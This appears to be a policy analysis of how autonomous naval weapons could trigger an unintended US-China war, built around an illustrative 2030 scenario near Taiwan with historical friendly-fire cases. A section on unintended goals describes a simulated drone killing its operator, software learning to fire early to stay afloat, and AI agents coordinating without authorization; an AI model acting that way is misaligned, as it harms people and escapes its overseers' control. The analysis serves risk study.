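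High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, at first bought many of the contracts. After about nine minutes they began selling too, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Their sales added to the trading volume, so the fund's program sold even faster. With few other buyers left, the fast traders then traded contracts among themselves.

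By 2:45:28, buyers were offering to take fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices steadied when trading resumed. By then the disorder had spread to individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. By 3:08 the futures had almost returned to their price before the drop.

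Kirilenko and colleagues examined the transactions in these futures on that day and the three days before, and found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices collapsed. The danger apparently came from combining their usual trading with one very large, careless seller. Two fleets could likewise pass all their own tests and still behave disastrously when they meet.

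The causes of the 2010 crash remain disputed. In 2015 the Justice Department charged a trader in London with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator said the trader's conduct was at least "significantly responsible" for one of the conditions behind the crash. If that is right, the crash also shows that people can exploit machines whose reactions they can predict, and an enemy would have good reason to try.

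### What markets have and battlefields lack

American exchanges now have circuit breakers, rules that automatically stop trading when prices move too far. According to the regulator's guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, for most of the trading day a 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 halts the whole market for 15 minutes. A 20% fall closes it until the next day. If the price of a single stock stays at the edge of its permitted range for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes.

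These pauses work because everyone has to obey them, but in 2010 they did not yet cover every exchange. CME Group, which runs the futures market where the selling began, says the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in several shares, but brokers' systems sent the orders elsewhere and prices kept falling. Accenture shares briefly traded at a cent.

In a war, no authority can order both sides to pause, and a fleet that stops firing while its enemy continues may be destroyed. Each military can still build limits into its own weapons, and the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes battlefield versions of circuit breakers.

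### Where the comparison fails

Weapons take time to reach their targets, unlike trades, which take effect almost instantly. If a shot takes 40 seconds to arrive and the vessel under attack needs 5 seconds to respond, one shot in each direction takes 90 seconds, so two vessels could have only six or seven exchanges in ten minutes. This travel time would slow a flash war but not rule it out. The 2010 crash took 13 minutes to reach the trading pause, and people still did not stop it in time.

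Autonomous weapons also run out of ammunition, whereas traders can keep selling each other the same contract. SOFREP reports that a former American carrier group commander said the number of shots a ship carries is probably the biggest consideration in defending it against drones. In the worked case, jamming cuts off 2 to 16 Chinese vessels from their supervisors. If each carries eight shots, they can fire 16 to 128 in total. That is a firm limit on the automated fighting, but 128 shots could kill a great many sailors, and their governments could then order further attacks.

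The comparison makes war look safer than it is in one respect. After the crash, the exchanges cancelled the trades made at absurd prices, including trades of Accenture shares at one cent, but nobody can undo the sinking of a ship.

The most important difference is that leaders can decline to delegate. Horowitz argues that leaders avoid limiting their own choices about escalation. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls that agreement "low-hanging fruit", since leaders are less likely to delegate this decision than any other. Letting an uncrewed boat return fire is a much smaller step, and both governments in the worked case have taken it. They could withdraw the permission during the standoff, but the order would have to reach the vessels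 before jamming cut them off.

Scharre thinks war at machine speed may be several decades away, and he stresses that militaries can choose how they use the technology. So a flash war across the whole western Pacific is not credible for 2030, but a local one among a few dozen vessels is plausible, because it requires only a night of jamming and weapons that can return fire.

### Tactical speed and political speed

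Air defence already works in seconds, and some cyber operations are just as fast. In January 2003 a self-copying program called Slammer infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet, about 75,000 of them, within ten minutes. Two limits on a flash war at sea, distance and ammunition, do not apply to such software. But preparing an attack on a particular military network can take months of secret work.

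People have hours to make some other military decisions, even at sea. In April 2026, during the American blockade of Iranian ports, the destroyer *Spruance* warned a merchant ship repeatedly over six hours before disabling its engines, according to US Central Command. That much time was available because the merchant ship was slow and was not attacking anyone. A planner who applied the missile-defence figures to every encounter would wrongly conclude that people never have time to decide.

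The decision to go to war is usually slower still. In October 1962 President Kennedy and his advisers debated for six days before he announced the blockade of Cuba. Brookings' *Artificial Intelligence, International Security, and the Risk of War* observes that wars often begin when an aggressor comes to believe it can win quickly and fairly easily, sometimes because of a new technology. Autonomous weapons could encourage that belief over several years of parades, exercises and optimistic briefings. A government that went to war for this reason would have had plenty of time to think, and the speed of the software on its boats would make little difference.

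In the worked case, the vessels act before either government can. Suppose their first exchange of fire lasts ten minutes, a reliable report takes half an hour to reach Washington and Beijing, and both leaders meet their advisers within two hours. The automated fighting would take up about 0.2% of the scenario's 72 hours. People make nearly all the later decisions, but by then ships are damaged, sailors may be dead, and neither government can quickly tell whether the other meant to attack.

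## Working out how people could lose control of the weapons

People have lost control of a weapon when it does something its commander did not intend and nobody can stop it in time. This can happen because the weapon malfunctions, or because it works as designed in a situation its designers never considered. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke note that any AI system is prone to performance failures, design flaws, unexpected behaviour and attacks by an adversary. An analyst also has to consider mistakes by the people who supervise the weapons and write their rules. The checklist for the worked case has six entries.

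| Failure | How it could begin | What could follow near Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | A vessel meets weather, jamming or behaviour that its tests did not cover | It takes a passing boat for an attacker and fires |
| Lost communications | Jamming or a fault cuts the link to the supervisor | The vessel acts on old orders and nobody can call it off |
| Deception or intrusion | An enemy feeds the vessel false signals or gets into its software | It attacks the wrong boat or fails to defend itself |
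| Overtrust | Supervisors have seen the software get hundreds of targets right | They approve a wrong one, or do not use their veto |
| Unexpected interaction | Each side's software reacts to the other's in ways neither could test | Defensive moves build up to an exchange of fire |
| Gradual delegation | Commanders under pressure hand over one more decision at a time | The vessels hold powers that nobody would have granted all at once |

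### The Patriot shootings

The two friendly aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003 were a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, and three airmen died. The operator's acceptance of the software's mistake was only one of the causes of the Tornado's loss. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that the jet's friend-or-foe system, which sends coded signals to show that an aircraft is friendly, had failed. The crew did not know this because a power failure had also disabled the warning light.

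The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that the friend-or-foe system had performed very poorly throughout the war, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot batteries had weak links to other radars and sometimes to their own headquarters. The Patriot also ran in a largely automatic mode, and the army had trained operators to trust it. That made sense for a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties around them.

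The automation worked against the nine missiles, none of which did any damage. Still, the U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the share of engagements that hit friendly forces at 18%, which matches two wrongful engagements out of eleven. The Patriots shot down one friendly aircraft per roughly 20,000 sorties. A pilot judging whether it is safe to fly needs the rate per sortie, but an operator whose screen shows a target needs the 18% figure, because it measures how often the targets that Patriots fired at were friendly.

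### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed about 290 people. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the ship's Aegis system had accurately tracked the aircraft as it climbed along a civilian route. But the crew told their captain that it was a fighter diving towards them.

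The error began when a sailor checked the aircraft's identity and received a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. His equipment may still have been pointing at the airfield the airliner had left, where a military aircraft could have answered. Another sailor then reported that the aircraft was losing height, though his own screen would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air threats had the same data but did not check it. He told investigators that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

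Investigators suggested that the crew had interpreted what they saw as the attack they expected, an error psychologists call scenario fulfilment. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* quotes the report's phrase for this, "unconscious distortion of data". The ship was already fighting Iranian gunboats, and intelligence reports had warned of an assault that weekend.

Two senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, the American commander for the region, thought the last report of a dive may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it. The aircraft had come from a military airfield, was heading straight for the ship and did not answer warnings, so to Crowe it would have looked hostile at any height. (He placed the main blame on Iran.)

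If Crowe was right, replacing the crew with software might not have saved the airliner. Local orders required ships to label every aircraft from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and software following this rule could have fired too, even with perfect data. The staff of Indo-Pacific Command therefore have to test the rules they give a vessel as well as its ability to recognize a boat.

### Overtrust

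Telling supervisors to be more sceptical of the machine would have helped in Kuwait, where the Patriot operators believed software that was wrong, but it might have done harm in the Gulf, where the *Vincennes* crew overlooked correct data.

After the Patriot shootings, the general in charge of air-defence training complained of an "unwarranted trust in automation" among crews. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that the army researchers he asked to investigate partly blamed "undisciplined automation" during the Patriot's development, meaning roughly that designers had automated tasks without working out what would be left for people to do, or whether people could do it. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* likewise traces overtrust to organizations and technical design as well as to users. If a navy responds to a wrongful shot only by retraining the operator, it will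 probably leave most of the cause in place.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

In December 2024 the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* mistook an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea for a Houthi cruise missile and shot it down. Both airmen ejected and survived. A second missile from the cruiser passed within one or two plane lengths of another jet. The Navy published its investigation a year later, and the investigators found the shooting entirely avoidable, according to *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025).

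TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser's friend-or-foe system was not working and that the sailors on watch did not know. Its data link to other ships and aircraft had failed repeatedly in the preceding hours. The crew had reduced the radar's coverage because a helicopter was landing. They also ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The investigators held the captain responsible and did not list AI among the causes. Two of these faults, the broken identification system and the unreliable data link, also appeared in the Patriot inquiry two decades earlier.

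AI may have contributed to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed at least 123 children. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the error was probably human. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* noted that a simple internet search could have prevented the strike. In September, Bloomberg reported a different account from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. Their list of causes, relayed in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), includes flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and an overreliance on AI.

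Erfan's headline presents one of several causes as the only one. Until the Pentagon publishes the review, planners can treat Minab as a probable case of people trusting a decision-support system too much. People chose the target, so it was not a failure of an autonomous weapon.

Two other incidents in 2026 seem to have involved crewed aircraft. On 2 March, three American F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait. Early reports blamed Kuwaiti air defences, but AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* describes later evidence that pointed to a Kuwaiti fighter. *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026) reports that an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 in the Middle East on 4 December, which the military attributed to "incorrect targeting". People misidentify targets even without AI, so planners should compare an autonomous vessel's error rate with a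 human crew's, not with zero.

### Lost links, deception and interaction

A vessel that loses its link loses contact with its supervisor and stops receiving information from other ships and aircraft. A drone overhead may have identified an approaching boat as a fishing vessel an hour earlier, but the cut-off vessel has to rely on its own sensors. The Defense Science Board described a Patriot battery in this position as "very much alone". Designers can program a vessel that loses its link to hold its fire, sail home or defend itself. In the worked case, both governments have chosen self-defense.

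An enemy can also exploit the difference between tests and reality. Paul Scharre recounts in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) how engineers spent six days teaching a robot's software to recognize people by having US Marines walk around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot undetected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. A human sentry would have noticed the pair under the box, who were giggling, but the software had learned only what Marines look like when they walk.

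Intrusion could be worse than deception because vessels of the same type run the same software. False signals might fool the few vessels within range, while someone who tampered with an update could affect the whole fleet. Supervisors might not find out until the vessels failed to respond.

Unexpected interactions between automated systems can happen without any enemy action. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon let software set their prices for a biology book, *The Making of a Fly*. One program charged 0.9983 times its rival's price, to be slightly cheaper, while the other charged 1.2706 times its rival's price. Each rule made some commercial sense. But 0.9983 × 1.2706 is about 1.27, so every round of adjustments raised both prices by about 27%, and one copy was on sale for more than $23 million before a person stepped in.

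Suppose American vessels move closer to any vessel that switches on its targeting radar, to see what it is doing, and Chinese vessels switch on their targeting radar when another vessel moves closer. Either rule would pass a test against a target that doesn't react. But when the two fleets meet, each reaction sets off the next until both sides' rules allow them to fire.

### Gradual delegation

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that "human-in-the-loop" once implied hands-on remote control and is coming to mean that a person presses a "go" button with little insight into what the weapon is doing or why. A navy could make the same change without deciding to. Its supervisors might start by approving each target, then approve groups of targets, then keep only a veto, and finally let the vessel fire without them if the communications link fails.

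Each step looks small compared with the one before, and there is a good argument for it, because without it the vessels would be slower or easier to sink. An official who asks only whether the next step is reasonable will keep approving them. In the worked case, the staff could compare each proposed change with the 2026 rules instead of last year's, and ask whether they would have approved all the changes since 2026 at once.

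### Repeated exposure

A failure that is very unlikely in one encounter can become likely over many. Suppose a vessel has a 0.1% chance of making a wrongful attack each time it meets another vessel. Over 1,000 independent encounters, the chance of no wrongful attack is 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. At the rate assumed earlier, the two fleets would have 1,000 close encounters in a month.

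| Chance of a wrongful attack in one encounter | At least one in 1,000 encounters | At least one in 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 1% | 9.5% |

The Defense Science Board used the same reasoning about the Patriot. With 41,000 flights and about 60 batteries, the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected to kill someone.

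Testers have trouble ruling out such low rates. To be 95% confident that the chance of a wrongful attack is below 0.1% per encounter, a navy needs about 3,000 realistic encounters in a row without one. For 0.001%, it needs about 300,000. Simulations can supply that many, but they include only the conditions that somebody thought to simulate.

### Why failures cluster

The 63% figure is correct only if encounters are independent, and they are not when vessels run identical software. If heavy rain and a certain kind of jamming cause one vessel to mistake a turning boat for an attacker, they will probably cause the same error in every other vessel in those conditions. Human crews make mistakes too, but two captains seldom make the same one at the same time.

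The *Gettysburg* investigation found a real example, a software problem in the friend-or-foe system. According to TWZ, a senior officer told reporters that the problem was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed across the fleet. More than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting.

As a rough calculation, suppose the 1,000 encounters are spread over 25 nights, with 40 on each. The software never fails on ordinary nights, but on 1% of nights the weather and jamming combine badly and each encounter carries a 10% chance of a wrongful attack. The average risk is still 0.1% per encounter, but the chance of at least one wrongful attack in the month falls from 63% to about 22%. However, on a bad night the fleet makes four wrongful attacks on average, and another government would find four much harder to accept as an accident than one.

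Clustering also makes the fault harder to find. A navy that tested its vessels on 100 randomly chosen nights would have a 37% chance of never meeting the bad conditions, and would then report a perfect record. One advantage of shared software is that engineers who find a fault can correct it on every vessel. The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting the Aegis faults since the *Gettysburg* shooting.

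### Are such accidents normal?

The Defense Science Board wrote that the Patriot shootings involved "a complex chain of events and failures". The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will always produce such chains. He began from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that operators neither expect nor see. In a tightly linked system, each event leads to the next so quickly that nobody can step in. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its staff are. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, not because they happen often. Extra safeguards may not help, since they are also parts that can fail, like the warning light in the Tornado.

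Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reached a more hopeful view in the 1980s by studying organizations that ran dangerous technology with few accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. In these high-reliability organizations, people train constantly, check each other's work, let the person who knows most make the decision, and report their own mistakes. On the carrier *Carl Vinson*, a sailor reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Commanders diverted airborne planes to bases on land while the crew searched, and held a ceremony the next day to commend the sailor.

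American submarines offer harder evidence. The Navy lost 16 of them outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced strict inspection and certification, and has since lost only one submarine, which had not been certified. But when the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he found a worrying number of close calls and mostly sided with Perrow.

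The hopeful theory depends on conditions that a fleet of autonomous vessels may not meet. A carrier's crew practises together for months, and anyone on deck can stop a landing. The *Gettysburg* belonged to a carrier group, but had operated with it for only seven of the previous 45 days. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy blamed a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", meaning that people did not speak up strongly enough. When an autonomous vessel loses its link, nobody is there to speak up. Submarine inspectors also look for leaks and bad welds, whereas an enemy would change its behaviour to defeat an inspection.

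Careful organizations can probably make wrongful attacks much rarer, mostly through what they do before the vessels sail, but planners should not assume they can eliminate them. In the worked case, neither navy has tried very hard. Both kept their near misses of 2029 secret, and the American navy did not go back and run the tests it had skipped.

### AI that pursues unintended goals

In 2023 an American colonel, Tucker Hamilton, told a conference that a drone in a simulation had killed its operator because the operator kept stopping it from destroying targets. The story spread around the world before Hamilton said he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment. The air force denied running any such simulation.

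Maas and colleagues note that machine-learning systems often reach the goals their designers set in unintended and sometimes hazardous ways. For example, a developer might train a vessel's software in simulation and reward it for keeping the vessel afloat. The software could then learn to fire early at any boat it hasn't clearly identified, because a destroyed boat can't shoot back. This failure passes the plausibility test for the worked case, and analysts can treat it as another cause of misidentification.

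Analysts should, for now, exclude the scenario in which a fleet secretly plans a war of its own. The evaluation group METR reported in August 2026 that general-purpose AI agents had coordinated with each other in ways nobody had authorized. But Horowitz and Kahn argue in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that weapons need narrower software, and that using a general-purpose model would greatly increase the testing needed to prove that a weapon works. Their argument describes the present, and extra testing requirements might not deter a navy that skips tests. Analysts should therefore restore the scenario if either country puts general-purpose models in charge of choosing targets.

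### The first shot in October 2030

In the worked case, it is 2 a.m. and raining hard east of Taiwan, and both sides are jamming. Thirteen of the 40 American vessels have lost contact. A Chinese uncrewed vessel turns sharply to avoid a fishing boat, and the turn takes it towards one of the 13.

The American vessel's link is down, so it does not receive a drone's report of the fishing boat. Its own sensors show only a fast contact that has changed course towards it. The navy completed a third of its planned tests under jamming, none of them in rain like this. The software classifies the turn as an attack, and the vessel fires under the permission that officials approved in 2028. Two more American vessels with the same software detect the turn and also fire.

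Several Chinese vessels nearby have also lost contact, and they return fire. The American supervisors' screens still show the 13 vessels where they were when the links failed.

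## Tracing the path from a first incident to a major war

The worked case opens with ten minutes of shooting between machines, and governments do not usually go to war over lost machines. People have to make several bad decisions in a row before the fighting escalates to attacks on bases and thousands of deaths. The analyst has to explain why each decision would have seemed reasonable to the people who made it.

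### Kahn's ladder as a writing tool

Herman Kahn's *On Escalation* (1965) offers a tool for tracing this path, a 44-rung ladder of the ways a crisis could grow. According to a review in The Harvard Crimson (1965), the ladder rises from an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, across six thresholds to "spasm war", in which a country fires everything it has. The historian Lawrence Freedman, quoted in Prospect, says it includes almost thirty ways of using nuclear weapons, starting at rung fifteen. Kahn wanted to show that even a nuclear war might grow in stages, with chances to stop.

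Most rungs on Kahn's escalation ladder are too severe for a fight between uncrewed boats, but the method still works. The writer lists what each side might do, in order of severity, and marks the thresholds that would count as escalation if crossed. These thresholds exist only in people's minds, and the two governments may not share them, so each needs its own ladder. Inadvertent escalation is most likely where the two ladders differ. In 1995, for example, NATO planners used Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defence site in Bosnia for purely practical reasons, but Serb leaders saw the new weapon as a major escalation.

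At each step in the escalation, the writer records what each side sees, what it wrongly infers, and how it could have avoided escalating further. If a step offers no way to avoid further escalation, the scenario is probably contrived.

According to Georgetown Security Studies Review, Kahn meant the ladder as an aid to understanding, not as a template for every crisis. He gave a chapter of the book to the metaphor's defects. One obvious defect is that climbing a ladder takes effort, whereas countries can escalate by accident. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) criticizes Cold War writing on escalation for relying on rational choice, since people might not choose rationally after a nuclear explosion. Recording each side's wrong inferences partly remedies this, because the writer has to assume that people will misunderstand.

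### Accident or order?

After a machine fires, the government it fired on has to judge whether a person ordered the shot. A similar question arose in June 2019, when Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. The Iran Primer, a website of the United States Institute of Peace, collected the statements that followed. The commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards called the shot a clear and decisive message, but President Trump found it "hard to believe it was intentional" and suspected "someone loose and stupid". Vice President Pence also doubted that Iran's top leaders had authorized it.

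American leaders treated the attack as a possible mistake even though Iran had openly claimed it, perhaps because they wanted to avoid escalation. A government can also refuse to believe that an attack was a mistake, as China did after the 1999 embassy bombing, which the United States blamed on bad maps.

Autonomous weapons make a government's claim that it did not order an attack more plausible but less informative. If an autonomous American vessel sinks a Chinese one, Washington can truthfully say that nobody ordered the attack. But a government that had ordered it would say the same thing, so the statement alone should hardly change Beijing's estimate of whether the attack was deliberate. Washington would be more persuasive if it offered something a guilty government would not want to provide, such as the vessel's own recordings or an immediate withdrawal of the rest of the fleet.

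### Losing a machine

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) uses the contrast to introduce "remote-controlled restraint", the idea that a government that loses a drone retaliates less than one that loses a crewed aircraft, because it feels less anger and less need to weaken its rival's forces. Lin-Greenberg's wargames with national security professionals support the idea.

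The United States and China have had similar incidents. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines, and China returned it five days later. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Baldor (2023), in *US downs Chinese balloon, a flashpoint in US-China tensions*, reports that President Biden had wanted it down three days earlier, but his advisers preferred to wait until it was over water. China protested but did not retaliate with force.

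Governments take more risks with machines they are willing to lose. *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025) reports that Lin-Greenberg calls this a moral hazard in his book *The Remote Revolution*. He argues that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", which let countries clash in ways they would have avoided with crews aboard. Companies can now take such risks too. The Straits Times' *Commercial sea drone captures footage of Chinese warship in Philippine waters* (2026) describes how a small Californian firm sailed one of its sea drones close enough to a Chinese warship to film it.

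More incidents could cancel out the benefit of milder reactions. Suppose patrols by crewed ships lead to one shooting a year, with a 20% chance of serious escalation, while each shooting between uncrewed vessels has only a 1% chance. The uncrewed patrols are safer if they cause five shootings a year. At 30 a year, the chance that at least one escalates is 1 − 0.99<sup>30</sup>, or 26%, which is higher than the 20% with crews. The two risks are equal at about 22 uncrewed shootings a year.

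### Machines that cannot recognize restraint

A captain who sees an opponent turn away after one shot may guess that the opponent wants to stop. Software that classifies boats as attacking or not attacking cannot make that guess unless its designers anticipated the situation. Sacks adds that developers often program autonomous systems to decide quickly and exploit any opening. Such a system might fire during a pause that a person would see as an offer to stop.

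Designers could program a vessel to hold its fire whenever the other side does. An enemy who discovered this rule could stop firing just long enough to move into a better position, so commanders will be reluctant to adopt it.

Sacks also argues that autonomous weapons are most stable as a deterrent when they behave predictably and the enemy knows what will set them off, which he calls "tripwire deterrence". If the enemy believes in the tripwire but the weapons are untested or inconsistent, the defender is running a "tripwire bluff". The American fleet in the worked case is close to a bluff, and its commanders may not realize it. Beijing learned from the 2028 hearing that the vessels may return fire after losing contact, but the navy finished only a third of its tests under jamming.

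### Reasons to strike first

Commanders may shoot early because they think the first side to fire will win. AI Frontiers says many people now believe this about AI in every kind of conventional warfare, and compares this to the pre-1914 belief that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker. Both turned out to favour the defender. Sacks notes that Chinese strategy stresses seizing the initiative, often by escalating before the enemy can react.

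Whether striking first looks attractive depends on how likely an enemy attack seems. Suppose a commander expects to lose 20 units of force by striking first, 60 by letting the enemy strike first, and none if nobody attacks. Striking first is the better choice if the chance of an enemy attack is above 20/60, or about 33%. But if the war that follows would bring a further loss equivalent to 200 units, whoever starts it, the threshold rises to (200 + 20) / (200 + 60), or about 85%.

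An officer who counts only ships could therefore recommend an attack that a president considering the whole war should refuse. Each side may also strike because it fears that the other is about to, a problem the economist Thomas Schelling described in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). If Beijing knows that American officers are near their threshold for recommending an attack, it has to raise its estimate of how likely an American attack is, and Washington then has to do the same for a Chinese attack.

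### Networks that also serve nuclear forces

A conventional attack can threaten nuclear weapons without anyone intending it. Klare explains that the major powers use many of the same early-warning and communications links for their nuclear and conventional forces because it is cheaper and more convenient. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace calls this "entanglement". If the United States disabled a Chinese command network to stop conventional missiles, Chinese leaders might think their nuclear forces were the real target. A cyberattack could be especially confusing, because the victim may not know what the intruder plans to do next.

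China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so an American pilot who destroys a launcher may not know which kind it held. China has about 600 nuclear warheads and the United States about 3,700, according to AI Frontiers, so China has more reason to worry about losing some. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, but nobody outside its leadership knows whether the promise would hold if the leaders thought they were about to lose their nuclear weapons.

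### Seventy-two hours in October 2030

The timeline uses Taiwan time, which is also Beijing time and 12 hours ahead of Washington. All the times and casualties are illustrative.

1. Tuesday 15 October, 2:00 a.m. Vessels that have lost contact exchange fire. Supervisors on each side see their own vessels under attack and infer that the enemy was jamming them to prepare for it. Both could order every vessel they can still reach to turn away.

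2. Tuesday, 2:07 a.m. An American shot misses an uncrewed vessel and hits a Chinese frigate, killing 24 sailors. The frigate's captain assumes that a person aimed it. The American commander has no report of the hit and thinks the night has cost only machines. Either side could stop jamming long enough for a radio call.

3. Tuesday, 2:40 a.m. The shooting has been over for half an hour when the first reliable reports reach the capitals. Washington learns that China has sunk four American vessels, and Beijing learns that Americans have killed 24 sailors. The US defense secretary calls Beijing, but Chinese officials will not speak before their leaders have met. Washington takes the silence as a sign that China planned the attack, while Beijing suspects that the call is meant to delay its response. A Chinese officer could answer just to say that China is holding its fire.

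4. Tuesday, 6:00 a.m. The president, who still has not heard about the dead sailors, publicly accuses China of an unprovoked attack. Beijing assumes that he knows and is lying. A fabricated video of American sailors celebrating spreads across Chinese social media. The navy has recovered recordings that show its software mistaking a turn for an attack, and releasing them could change minds in Beijing. It refuses because they would reveal how the software works.

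5. Tuesday, 8:00 p.m. China has announced the deaths, and Washington has expressed regret without admitting fault. The president sends bombers and a second aircraft carrier towards Taiwan to deter retaliation. Chinese commanders see the forces they would expect before an American offensive, and urge their leaders to act before the carrier arrives. The United States could keep these reinforcements out of range and tell Beijing that it is doing so.

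6. Wednesday, 4:00 a.m. China fires missiles at a port and an airfield in Japan that support the American vessels, killing 90 Americans and 14 Japanese. Beijing considers this a limited punishment and announces that it has finished. Washington and Tokyo see the opening of a war and expect more missiles. China could have sunk uncrewed vessels instead, and the United States could still wait a day to see whether the announcement is true.

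7. Wednesday, 10:00 p.m. American forces attack the launchers, radars and command posts in eastern China that they hold responsible. They want to prevent another salvo. Chinese commanders lose links that their nuclear forces also use, and fear that an attack on those forces is next. American planners could leave the shared targets alone, at the price of more danger to their own bases.

8. Friday 18 October, 2:00 a.m. Thousands of people have died in attacks on ships and bases. China moves mobile missile launchers out of their garrisons to protect them. American analysts cannot tell which ones carry nuclear warheads, and warn that China may be preparing to use them. On Thursday an intermediary had proposed a halt with all forces staying where they were, but each government insisted that the other withdraw first.

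The case ends there, before either government decides to use a nuclear weapon. Its last four steps are all deliberate decisions, and each side thinks it is responding to the other. In the first few hours, a phone call or a recording might have corrected the mistakes easily. By Wednesday night, both governments have to answer for the deaths of their citizens, and the original malfunction hardly matters to them.

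Some of the less obvious steps have precedents. The Pentagon said that China declined a call from the American defense secretary just after the United States shot down the Chinese balloon in 2023. Sacks reports that Chinese military scholars have written about using limited force as a deterrent but have not worked out which uses of it an enemy would see as escalation, and the sixth step depends on that gap.

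### Who would decide to use a nuclear weapon

The worked case assumes that no machine launches anything, which seems sound. AI Frontiers gives several reasons why governments are unlikely to hand over launch decisions. Enemies could manipulate the data that the software relies on, and nobody has data from a real nuclear war to train it. An American law calls for a human in the loop, as does the 2024 Biden–Xi agreement. China gives authority over nuclear weapons to the chairman of its Central Military Commission, who is also the party leader. A review of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from China's army found none about nuclear decisions.

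Generals seem as reluctant as political leaders to delegate this decision. In 2019 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre and strongly favoured military AI, told Klare that nuclear command and control was the "one area where I pause".

The Soviet Union is a partial counterexample. In the 1980s it built a system called Perimeter, which would let a few officers in a bunker order retaliation if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership had failed. People would still have made the final decision, but fear of a surprise attack had persuaded the leaders to arrange much of the process beforehand. Chinese leaders who felt similarly vulnerable might do the same.

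AI could also make it more likely that a *person* decides to launch. AI Frontiers describes three ways:

- The insecurity that an arms race creates means that each government enters a crisis already expecting the worst.
- Deception and faulty analysis can mislead leaders about what is happening.
- Fast, manoeuvring missiles can avoid detection for longer. Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and choose a response, and these weapons could leave them fewer than ten.

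By the eighth step of the worked case, Chinese leaders have damaged radars, unreliable communications and two days of evidence that the Americans mean them harm. They would have more reason to believe a false warning than in peacetime, and less equipment to check it with.

A newer agreement covers more than nuclear weapons, at least on paper. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Both fleets in the worked case are breaking the agreement if "involved" means that a human must approve each shot, but neither is breaking it if a human only has to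 decide to send the vessels out.

### Swarms as weapons of mass killing

Some writers imagine an autonomous weapons race ending differently, with swarms of small drones killing people on the scale of a nuclear attack. Maas and colleagues review the dispute over this idea. The physicist Anthony Aguirre has estimated that drones capable of killing 100,000 people could cost as little as $40 million. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone swarms, thinks they could be as destructive as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but probably not as destructive as most larger nuclear weapons.

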